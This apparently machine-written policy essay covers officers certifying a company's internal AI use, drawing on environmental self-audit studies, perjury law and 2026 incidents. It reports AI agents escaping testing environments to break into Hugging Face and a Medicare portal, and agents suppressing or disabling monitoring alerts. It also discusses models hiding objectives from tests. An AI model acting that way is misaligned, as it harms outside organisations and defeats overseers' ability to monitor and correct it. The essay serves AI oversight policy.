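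Companies face a similar problem when they audit themselves. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that companies can do this more cheaply and effectively than a regulator. But they may avoid it because the regulator could use the findings against them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to solve this in 1995 with its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives penalties for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations they find themselves.

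The EPA called the policy a success because many companies used it. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, count nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. But Pfaff and Sanchirico compared these disclosures with the violations that EPA enforcement staff found, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. The disclosures were more likely than the staff's findings to concern failures to file reports.

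Companies may have avoided looking for serious problems, or found them and kept quiet. The policy's rules could also explain part of the difference. The policy did not cover violations that had caused serious harm or might have posed an imminent and substantial danger, so companies had less reason to report them. An AI law with the same exclusion would discourage the most important reports.

### What inspectors found when they checked

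It is hard to measure how truthful self-reports are, because inspectors usually visit companies they already suspect. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, avoided this problem by working with Norway's environmental agency, which chose companies at random. The agency drew them from about 2,000 importers of Asian goods that might contain hazardous substances, such as toys and electronics. It required some of the chosen companies to complete an audit form and post it back, and sent an official to others to fill in the same form.

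Between 2008 and 2010 the agency completed 420 self-audits and 114 visits. It found at least one violation in 54% of the visits but only 30% of the self-audits. Telle describes this as 80% fewer, but it is about 44% fewer. Because the companies were selected at random, the two groups should have had similar rates of real violations, so many of the companies that checked themselves must have missed or hidden something. Telle could not determine how many had lied and how many had misunderstood the rules.

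His results show roughly how much an official could learn from a clean self-report. Suppose the visits found every violator and every compliant company reported itself clean. Out of 100 companies, 70 would have reported themselves clean but only 46 complied, so a clean report was true about 66% of the time. That is better than the 46% an official could have assumed without a report, but well short of the 98% in the calculation where only one violator in ten signs.

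Telle also tested whether companies respond to a warning. The agency sent some of them a letter announcing many more audits and reminding them of their legal duties. It later found violations at 41% of these companies, compared with 33% of those that received no letter. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the warning helped.

The maximum penalty for breaking Norway's environmental rules was 15 years in prison, but the agency rarely sought prosecution. It normally began with another letter asking the company to correct the problem, so a company could wait until an inspector found something and then cooperate. Telle notes that such a system gives companies a reason to stay uninformed about the rules. A state that always forgave a false AI summary once the developer corrected it would create the same incentive.

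Actual audits worked better than the warning. Companies that the agency had audited the year before had a violation rate of 26%, compared with 41% for the others. A visit reduced the later violation rate by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit by 12. Completing the form may have taught some companies what the rules required, which is encouraging for self-certification. But most of the follow-up checks were also self-audits, so some companies may only have learned to fill in the form more carefully.

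An outside check doesn't help much if the company controls the checker. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors they were required to hire to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%.

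If every compliant plant received a clean report, out of 100 plants, 41 complied and 93 had clean reports, so only 44% of clean reports were true. That is barely above the 41% of all plants that complied, so a clean report gave the state almost no information.

Duflo and colleagues then tested a different system on a randomly chosen group of plants in a two-year experiment. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. If the particulate reports improved by as much, a clean report would have been true about 80% of the time.

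Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. AI developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, as plants did under the old system, and the law doesn't provide for anyone to repeat the audit.

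### Should officials trust companies that confess?

Some companies do disclose their violations, mostly when they think the regulator is about to find them anyway. Toffel and Short review earlier studies in which companies were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or prosecution, or if they worked in a heavily inspected industry or region. The EPA has made use of this by inviting small steel mills to disclose violations before it and the states began inspecting the mills more often.

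*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But a working-paper version found strong evidence of this only among facilities with clean records, and none among those with a history of problems. An agency may therefore learn more from disclosures by companies that were already careful than from disclosures by the ones it worries about.

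Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had poor records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

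They also found that facilities were more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Deterrence alone does not easily explain this. The threats may have weakened some facilities' sense of commitment, or facilities may have promised just to make the regulator go away, without ever meaning to change much. In either case, a company's signature needs more checking when it was given under pressure.

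Regulators tend to inspect companies less after they disclose violations, according to Toffel and Short. This saves money and rewards honesty, and it may be reasonable for companies with good records. But if a state also inspected AI developers less whenever they signed a certificate, signing would itself reduce the chance that a lie was discovered. If that chance fell from 10% to 2%, the head of research's expected loss from a knowing lie would drop from $400,000 to $80,000, and she would have more to gain by signing.

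## Could anyone prove that an officer lied about internal AI use?

A prosecutor could prove that an officer lied if she had signed a precise statement of fact and a surviving log or message showed that she knew it was false. Few statements about internal AI use are that precise, and none of the incidents that came to light in 2026 clearly shows an executive lying to the government. A law can avoid the need to prove a lie by punishing officers who fail to take reasonable care, as British banking law does, but such a law also punishes people who never lied.

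Suppose California required a signature, and Larkfield's head of research signed the summary containing the sentence "We monitor every internal agent that has access to our training code." To convict her, a prosecutor would generally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the sentence was a factual claim, that it was false and material, and that she knew it was false.

### Facts and opinions

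The sentence about monitoring makes a factual claim, because anyone with the list of agents and the logs can check it. If the summary instead said, "We believe our monitoring is adequate," that would be an opinion, and it would be a lie only if the head of research didn't believe it.

The US Supreme Court considered such statements in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug makers. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, Omnicare might have misled investors if it never consulted a lawyer or if it knew that the government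 disagreed.

The same reasoning could apply to Larkfield's opinion if nobody had looked at the logs, or if the security team had told the head of research that the monitoring was failing. However, *Omnicare* was a civil case about a share offering, and the Court said a speaker doesn't have to mention every fact that weighs against the opinion. Leaving out one engineer's complaint among twenty reassuring reports might not make the opinion misleading.

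### Vague words and literally true answers

California's SB 53 refers to a developer's decision to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines twelve terms, but not "extensively" or "internal use". Suppose Larkfield gives a new model to a team of 30 engineers, who let it write most of their code. The head of research could say that this is not extensive use, because the company's other 2,000 employees have never used the model. An official might answer that those 30 engineers build the next model. Both positions are reasonable, so it would be hard to call her statement a lie.

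Courts have refused to let perjury cases rest on vague words. In 1955 a federal judge dismissed the main charges against Owen Lattimore, a scholar of Asia who had told a Senate subcommittee that he was not a follower of the "Communist line". The judge thought the phrase meant different things to different people, so a jury could only guess what Lattimore had understood by it.

A precise question doesn't help prove that an officer lied if the officer truthfully answers a different one. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer for the creditors of a bankrupt film company asked its president, Samuel Bronston, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction. It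 held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness means to mislead, and that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

If a state form asked whether any agent had run without monitoring, Larkfield could write that its security team reviews agent logs every day. That would be true of the agents that have logs. An official reading the form couldn't follow up on the spot, so she would have to notice that Larkfield hadn't answered the question and write back.

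The Supreme Court took a similar view of a different offence in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he told the people collecting its debts that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. The Court held that the federal law on false statements to banks and related agencies does not cover statements that are misleading but true.

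SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements, so the state could still seek a penalty from Larkfield for a carefully worded half-truth, though the officer who wrote it may escape a perjury charge.

### Could the falsehood have influenced anyone?

Under the usual federal test, which the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a statement is material if it could naturally influence a decision by the body that receives it. An officer could argue that her summary had no decision to influence. The state AI laws don't require officials to approve internal use or even review the summaries.

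This defence would probably fail for an important falsehood, because the test is whether the statement could have influenced a decision, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone relied on it. But the officer's argument would be stronger if the office had received forty such summaries and never asked a question about any of them. A state that wants to punish false reports should therefore be able to show that it uses the reports it receives.

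### Proving what the officer knew

Many certificates include the words "to my knowledge", which change what a prosecutor has to prove. If Larkfield's sentence doesn't include them, the prosecutor can use the logs to show that it was false, and then turn to what the head of research knew. Adding the words makes the sentence false only if she knew about the twelve agents, so the prosecutor can't show that it was false from the logs alone.

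A court may treat a company as knowing more than any one of its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. It approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, so the jury could add one clerk's knowledge of the withdrawals to another employee's knowledge of the rule. Other courts have been wary of this approach. It also applies only to companies, so combining the engineer's knowledge of the separate machines with the head of research's knowledge of the summary would not show that she lied.

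Deliberate ignorance can take the place of knowledge, but it is harder to prove than it sounds. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court required that a person believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The head of research would probably meet both requirements if she suspected that some agents were unmonitored and told her deputy not to send her the list. She would meet neither if she was busy and never thought about it.

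The best evidence would be a record made at the time, such as an engineer's message to her, her reply, or a draft of the summary with the number 388 crossed out. SB 53 does little to preserve such records. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, but the law's reporting rules don't require it to keep the logs behind a confidential summary. Larkfield could delete old agent logs every 90 days as routine maintenance, long before anyone asked for them. Deleting them to obstruct an investigation would be a crime, but prosecutors would have to prove that intent too.

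The good-faith exception is less of an obstacle in a civil case against the company. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists the exception among late amendments that softened the law. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary, guessed that it would be "pretty hard to prove the contrary in court". That seems too pessimistic, because the statement must have been reasonable as well as honest, and a statement that nobody had checked may not have been reasonable. The law doesn't specify whose good faith counts, so it is less clear what happens if the lawyer who drafted the summary was honest and careful but an engineer knew that it was wrong.

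### How a falsehood might come to light

Evidence would most likely come from employees. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press criticised the danger test as stricter than ordinary whistleblower law, which usually protects a good-faith concern. An employee who knows that a summary is false doesn't have to meet that test, because a materially false statement is itself a breach of the act. But late amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors, and developers often hire outside firms for testing and security work.

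Auditors will look inside developers only in Illinois, and only from 2028. Journalists and watchdog groups can compare a company's public promises with its public documents, but they can't see the confidential summaries. Victims of an incident may know about it before the developer does. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Incidents come to light this way only if the agents damage someone outside the company who notices.

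Even an official with legal power to demand documents can struggle to get them. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News, in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, that the company looked forward to providing information. Bonta sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court has yet to decide who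 is right. If the state's account is accurate, its investigators had spent weeks asking for records that an officer would have had to read before signing a certificate.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A public allegation in February 2026 by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, shows how these difficulties combine. The group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the case might become the first test of the law.

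OpenAI's framework ranks models by how dangerous their abilities are. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch, though its safety report said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. At High, the framework calls for several protections, including safeguards for large-scale internal deployment that are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

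OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model had high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It also said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy.

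The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, and that the company could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global tests of how well models complete tasks alone. OpenAI had said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

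The critics' best point is that a framework doesn't restrain a company much if the company can explain what it means on the day it releases a model. But if an OpenAI officer had signed a certificate stating that every safeguard required by the framework was in place, and she sincerely accepted the company's reading, she wouldn't have lied, even if a court later preferred the Midas Project's reading. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance" with frontier safety laws. That is close to the statement in *Omnicare*, so the question would be whether OpenAI was really confident and what it knew when it said so.

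A rule's ambiguity doesn't always protect the person who relies on it. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), two pharmacy chains argued that they could not have knowingly overcharged the government, because "usual and customary" price could be read in more than one way. The Supreme Court unanimously held that whether they acted knowingly under the False Claims Act depended on what they had actually believed. If an OpenAI executive had written in January that the framework plainly required the safeguards, a later argument about ambiguity would be much less convincing, but nobody has published such a message.

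The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Its November suit centres on the Hugging Face attack, and the front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

The dispute resumed after that attack. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His question is fair for those models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's February statement about GPT-5.3-Codex was false, because the attack involved a newer model and an unreleased one.

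Johnston was also cautious about "Critical", the level above High in OpenAI's framework. The company says that it will halt development of a model that reaches this level, which a model can do by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in well-defended systems. Johnston thought that a plain reading covered the Hugging Face models, but accepted that the phrase might require more serious flaws than the ones they had used. A prosecutor would have trouble proving that an officer found the phrase unambiguous, since even the company's main critic accepts that it can be read another way.

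### What would a certificate signed on June 30 have caught?

Three incidents that became public later in 2026 offer a rough test. In this hypothetical, each developer had to certify on June 30 that its signing officer, after inquiry, knew of no serious incident involving its internal models since April 1 that the company had not reported to the state. On that date, each incident was either unknown to the company, known but undisclosed, or already disclosed.

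Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during evaluations, in incidents dating back to April. OpenAI's agents got into a Medicare portal in June. The company learned of this in August and told the government in September. On July 20, OpenAI disclosed an internal deployment that it had paused.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Status on June 30 |
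|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | From April | By July 30 at the latest | Not public; known only if staff had already recognised the breaches |
| OpenAI's access to a Medicare portal | June | August | Unknown to the company |
| OpenAI's paused internal deployment | By July 20 | By July 20 at the latest | Not public; known only if the problem had appeared by then |

The Medicare case is the clearest example. An OpenAI officer who signed on June 30 would have believed what they were signing, so a prosecutor would have had no case. The government also would not have learned of the access sooner from a quarterly certificate, because OpenAI learned of it in August and the next certificate would not have been due until September 30. A duty to correct earlier statements, like the one exporters already have, would have applied in August.

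The paused deployment is the most likely of the three to have produced a false certificate. A company pauses a deployment because someone has noticed a problem, and it usually takes time to investigate, decide and publish an account. OpenAI made its disclosure only 20 days after June 30. If the relevant staff had raised the problem in June, an officer who asked them would have had to report it or lie, but if it first appeared in July, the certificate would have been true.

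Anthropic knew of the breaches by July 30 at the latest, when it announced them. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. That timing would fit a search of old records prompted by the attack, but the dates alone can't prove it. If Anthropic had found the breaches before June 30, they would belong with the known but undisclosed incidents. Even then, a company might have told California privately in its summary, and nobody outside the state government could see that.

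Anthropic's case also shows how a certificate could be literally true but nearly useless. The breaches happened while the company was testing its models, and so did the attack on Hugging Face. An officer could argue that testing a model isn't "internal use" and leave both out of the certificate. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but its summary clause mentions only risk from internal use.

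The Hugging Face attack came after June 30, but the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. A clean certificate might have been a lie if someone responsible saw the signs in June and ignored them, at least if that person told the signing officer, but it would have been an honest mistake if staff missed them.

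The complaint also says that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If any of these incidents happened between April and June, an unqualified statement that there had been none would have been false, but the officer would have lied only if she knew of one.

The inquiry needed to support a certificate might have mattered more than the signature. CBS News reports that OpenAI disclosed its agents' unexpected dealings with US government websites in September, after reviewing unanticipated behaviour by its models. If a certificate had required a similar review before June 30, staff might have found some of these problems weeks earlier. They might also have found nothing, since an agent's records can be hard to interpret before anyone knows what to look for. Early in October, according to the Associated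 Press' account of the complaint, OpenAI reported it had discovered that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An officer who had checked only the alerts could have seen no sign of a problem and signed in good faith.

### Rules that don't require proof of knowledge

A legislature can make an officer liable without requiring proof that she knew her statement was false. The mildest such standard is negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable person in her job would have taken. Larkfield's head of research might be negligent if she signed without asking for the list of agents, even if she had never heard of the twelve. US regulators already use this standard in some civil cases, including the SEC's case against Boeing's former chief executive.

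Bonta's suit against OpenAI uses laws that work similarly for the company. California's unfair competition law bans business practices likely to deceive the public, and the state generally doesn't have to prove intent. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", but the state may not need to show which executive knew what. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so the total would depend on how a court counts violations. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common device in California that lets a plaintiff add people later.

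The Florida Attorney General's Office has gone further in a separate case about ChatGPT's effects on the public. It is seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct" as OpenAI's founder and chief executive, so the office still has to prove something about his state of mind.

The strictest American approach is the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine. *United States v. Park* (1975) arose after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse owned by Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to Acme's president, John Park, who said he had asked the responsible managers to deal with the problem. A second inspection found that conditions had improved but rodents remained. A jury convicted Park of five minor offences under food law, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

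The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The government had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It didn't have to prove that he knew about the rodents or took part in storing food near them. An officer can defend herself by showing that she was powerless to prevent the violation.

Fines under the doctrine are usually small, but courts have sometimes sentenced officers to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company linked to a large salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

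*Park* would not help a prosecutor prove that a certificate was a lie, because the doctrine holds an officer responsible for the violation itself, which in Park's case was a dirty warehouse. To use it on Larkfield, a legislature would first have to make it an offence to run agents without monitoring, which none of the three state AI laws does. The head of research could then be guilty on the day the twelve agents started, whether or not she ever signed a summary.

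### How Britain treats senior bankers

Britain holds senior bank managers to a standard of reasonable care. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament decided that banks had divided responsibility so widely that regulators could rarely hold any individual to account. Since 2016, banks have needed regulators' approval to appoint senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. A regulator can fine or ban her if the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas and she did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in her position.

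Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps. The government dropped that plan before the rules took effect, so the regulator has to prove that a manager didn't take those steps. The regulator doesn't have to prove that she knew of the breach, and she can't argue that it was someone else's responsibility, because her name is on the statement.

Carlos Abarca's case is close to what an AI law might produce. He was chief information officer of the bank TSB when it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018, and many customers couldn't reach their accounts afterward. In 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined him £81,620. It found that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that the supplier running the system was ready. He hadn't lied to anyone, but he had accepted a comforting statement without enough checking,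 as Larkfield's head of research did when she relied on last quarter's sentence.

British regulators can also punish a manager over a misleading letter without a criminal trial. In 2019 Barclays wrote to the Financial Conduct Authority about its chief executive Jes Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The letter wrongly said that the two were not close, and Staley had approved it. The authority found that he had acted recklessly and banned him from senior jobs in finance. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, with a fine of £1.1 million. But it is much easier to show that Staley knew the facts about his own friendship than to show what an executive knew about 400 agents.

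### Is it fair to punish someone who didn't know?

The objection is that punishment should depend on what a person chose to do. Park ran a company with hundreds of shops and had told competent people to clean the Baltimore warehouse, and it is hard to see what more he should have done. Three of the nine justices dissented, partly because they thought the jury should have had to find that he was negligent. The objection is stronger for AI, because a developer may not be able to predict what a model will do, and some models have hidden their behaviour from the people monitoring them. Careful candidates might also refuse a job in which a hidden fault could end their careers, leaving it to less careful people.

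However, a rule that protects everyone who didn't know is also unfair. It favours executives who never ask over those who do, and it puts the engineer who wrote a worrying email at greater legal risk than the boss who never read it. Executives also choose their jobs, and shareholders pay them well partly for taking this responsibility. They can hire more staff, delay a project or refuse to sign. The British test requires only reasonable steps, so a manager who checked the logs sensibly but was deceived by a colleague or a model should have a defence.

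The reply is convincing for fines and bans, but much less so for prison. A regulator can remove a careless executive from her post to protect the public without calling her a criminal, just as it can take a careless pilot's licence. Imprisoning her for an error she didn't know about would need a stronger reason than the difficulty of proving that she knew. The British approach also requires some way to decide which steps were reasonable. When regulators judged Abarca, they could draw on decades of bank examinations, internal audits and earlier failures. AI developers have run large numbers of internal agents for only a year or two, so an officer who did what every other developer was doing could plausibly claim to have acted reasonably, even if all of them were doing too little.

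## What would a workable certificate of internal AI use contain?

A workable certificate would contain a few facts that someone can check against records, a list of known failures, and an account of what the officer did before signing. It could fit on one page, with detailed lists attached. No AI law prescribes such a certificate, so the wording and figures below are illustrative. They show how Larkfield might have completed one for the quarter in which a research team started the twelve unmonitored agents.

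> **Certificate of internal AI use, July 1 to September 30**
>
> 1. **Models.** Schedule A lists every frontier model Larkfield used or tested internally this quarter, including unreleased models.
> 2. **Access and autonomy.** 400 agents had write access to our training code. The longest any of them worked without a person's approval was nine hours. They made 20,000 code changes, and our staff reviewed 3,000 of them.
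> 3. **Safeguards.** Our monitoring system logged every agent with write access to training code, except as stated in item 4. Schedule B lists the other safeguards our frontier AI framework requires for these models, and the record showing whether each one worked.
> 4. **Known exceptions.** Twelve agents ran without logging from August 11 to September 24. Schedule C gives the cause, what the agents could change, and every other failure that lasted more than an hour.
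> 5. **Inquiry.** Before signing, I obtained the list of agents from the access-control records. A person outside the research division compared it with the monitoring logs. I received signed statements from the managers in Schedule D, asked each of them about exceptions, and read every safety concern staff raised this quarter.
> 6. **Compliance.** ☐ Larkfield followed its framework. ☒ Larkfield did not follow section 4 of its framework. It corrected the failure on September 24.
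> 7. **Corrections and records.** Larkfield will correct any error in this certificate within ten business days of learning of it, and will keep the supporting records for five years.
>
> **Head of safety:** I declare under penalty of perjury that item 5 is true, and that items 1 to 4 and 6 are true to my knowledge after that inquiry.
>
> **Chief executive:** I have read this certificate. I gave the head of safety the staff and records she requested, and I did not ask her to leave anything out.

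### What each item is for

Item 1 covers tests as well as ordinary use, so an officer couldn't leave out an incident like the Hugging Face attack by calling it a test. Frontier models are easy to list because they cost so much to train that developers keep track of each one. Modified copies are harder to list because research teams may make hundreds of them, so Schedule A would group them by parent model and identify any that lack the usual safeguards.

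The state learns from item 2 how much the agents can do alone. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes similar figures. Developers would report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated their AI research. The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of agents' output that a person examined. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the agents had replaced, but only as a supplement.

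A review rate can mislead if the state doesn't know how many people reviewed the changes. If one engineer reviewed all 3,000 of Larkfield's changes over 60 eight-hour days, she reviewed 50 a day and spent an average of less than ten minutes on each. ARI would therefore also test whether supervisors can realistically assess all the work they receive and intervene before an agent's output is used.

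Item 3 relies on records from two separate systems. The access-control system shows which agents hold credentials, or digital keys, for the training code, and the monitoring system shows which agents sent logs. At Larkfield, 400 agents hold credentials and 388 sent logs. If the company took both figures from the monitoring system, they would match and nobody would notice the twelve missing agents. The comparison would still miss an agent that uses an engineer's credentials, so Larkfield would also have to ban credential sharing.

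The list of exceptions in item 4 has no materiality test, because a company might decide that twelve agents out of 400 were immaterial. The one-hour cutoff is a compromise, since an official who received a list of every two-minute outage would struggle to find the serious failures in it. But an agent can do a lot of damage in less than an hour, so a legislature might want no cutoff for agents that can alter the monitoring system.

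Item 5 describes the officer's own conduct, so she knows whether it is true. She doesn't have to compare the records herself, but whoever does should be from outside the research division, since the researchers who started the agents have a reason not to look for them.

Item 6 lets an honest officer sign even in a quarter when the company failed to comply, much like the acknowledgement of noncompliance that New York accepts from banks. Without it, Larkfield's head of safety would have to refuse to sign or find wording vague enough to hide the problem. A company could abuse the item by admitting the same failure every quarter and never fixing it. The state could respond by examining any developer that misses its own deadline for fixing a failure.

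Item 7 is partly about routine record-keeping. If Larkfield deleted its logs after 90 days, it would lose the log for July 1 on September 29, before anyone had signed the certificate.

### Which statements can someone check?

A certificate that said only "Larkfield appropriately managed the risks from internal use" would be much easier to write, but even an official with all of the company's records couldn't prove it false, because people can disagree about what was appropriate.

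| Statement | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| The monitoring system logged every agent that had write access to training code | One agent with credentials and no log |
| Staff reviewed 3,000 of the agents' 20,000 code changes | Review records that give a different total |
| Security staff opened every high-priority alert within 24 hours | One alert that they opened late or never opened |
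| Larkfield appropriately managed the risks from internal use | Nothing that Larkfield would have to accept |
| None of our models has a hidden objective | Evidence of such an objective, though no present test could show that the statement is true |

Only some of the promises in most developers' frameworks can be checked. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest that a reviewer could turn a framework into a list of controls and check whether the company has implemented each one. For example, "We monitor internal agents" might become three controls, covering which agents send logs, who reads the alerts and how quickly. For work that can't be assessed with a yes or no, such as investigating alerts, the reviewer could instead rate how mature the company's process is.

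A company can pass a checkable test and still be unsafe. For example, Larkfield could log all 400 agents without anyone reading the logs, so Schedule B should cover the alerts too. Agents inside OpenAI were able to suppress monitoring alerts, so an officer should also check whether the agents could change the records she relies on.

### What model testing can't support

No officer should have to certify that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but conceals from its developer. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's behaviour can't rule one out. A model that hides its goal whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model that never had the goal. More skilful testing makes hiding harder but doesn't remove the problem.

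Seth and Sankarapu want claims about hidden objectives to be supported by evidence from inside the model as well as by behavioural tests. They accept that behavioural tests are good evidence for many other claims, including that a model has a particular ability or that its bias stays within a certain range. One method for getting evidence from inside the model is a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests for a pattern in the model's internal activity. They cite experiments in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

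Even with those figures, an officer couldn't certify that deception was absent. Suppose Larkfield's agents give a million responses in a quarter and 100 are deceptive. The probe would miss up to five of the deceptive responses and flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. The researchers also had access to the models' internal workings, which independent evaluators usually lack, and Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods aren't yet mature enough to settle the question.

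They are right that tests cannot prove a model has no hidden goals, but regulators rarely need such proof. A model that passes many varied tests is probably safer than one that fails them, and an official can use that information. They also overstate what California's SB 53 demands. It requires a summary of any assessment the developer has made, and a developer can comply without such proof. An officer can truthfully certify which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, and what they found.

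### Who should sign?

Of the possible signers, the chief executive has the most power. She controls the budget and the release date, and nobody can overrule her if she insists on monitoring the twelve agents. But she knows about the agents only through other people. The head of safety is more likely to understand the records but may have no authority to stop a project. Larkfield's head of research knows the agents best but is the worst choice, because her teams would lose time if they had to shut any down.

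The model certificate has two signers because each can vouch for different things. The head of safety vouches for the facts and her inquiry, while the chief executive vouches for her own conduct, including whether she gave the head of safety enough staff and records. ARI would have each developer name an officer responsible for implementing its framework, which would at least keep the company from choosing a convenient signer at the last minute.

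Larkfield could also replace a head of safety who refused to sign. The law could give her the protection that arms exporters' empowered officials have, and require the company to tell the state whenever a designated signer refuses or leaves during the quarter. A state official could then call the signer and ask why.

### Knowledge, inquiry and the oath

A law that punishes only knowing lies is fair to officers, but it rewards those who ask few questions. A duty of reasonable inquiry removes that reward, but nobody has yet established what counts as reasonable when a company runs hundreds of AI agents. The model certificate avoids this problem by listing the steps of the inquiry.

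A fixed list could become a formality, though. Larkfield might keep risky agents out of the access-control records because everyone knows the officer checks there. The state would have to revise the list regularly, using what inspectors had found elsewhere.

The case for an oath depends on which government receives the certificate. Lying to a federal agency is a crime even without an oath, so adding "under penalty of perjury" to a federal filing would do little. An oath would matter more in California, because it is uncertain whether the state's law on false filings covers a risk summary. California could avoid the dispute over perjury that surrounded SB 1047 by requiring an unsworn statement and declaring that the false-filing law applies to it.

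### Time to correct an error

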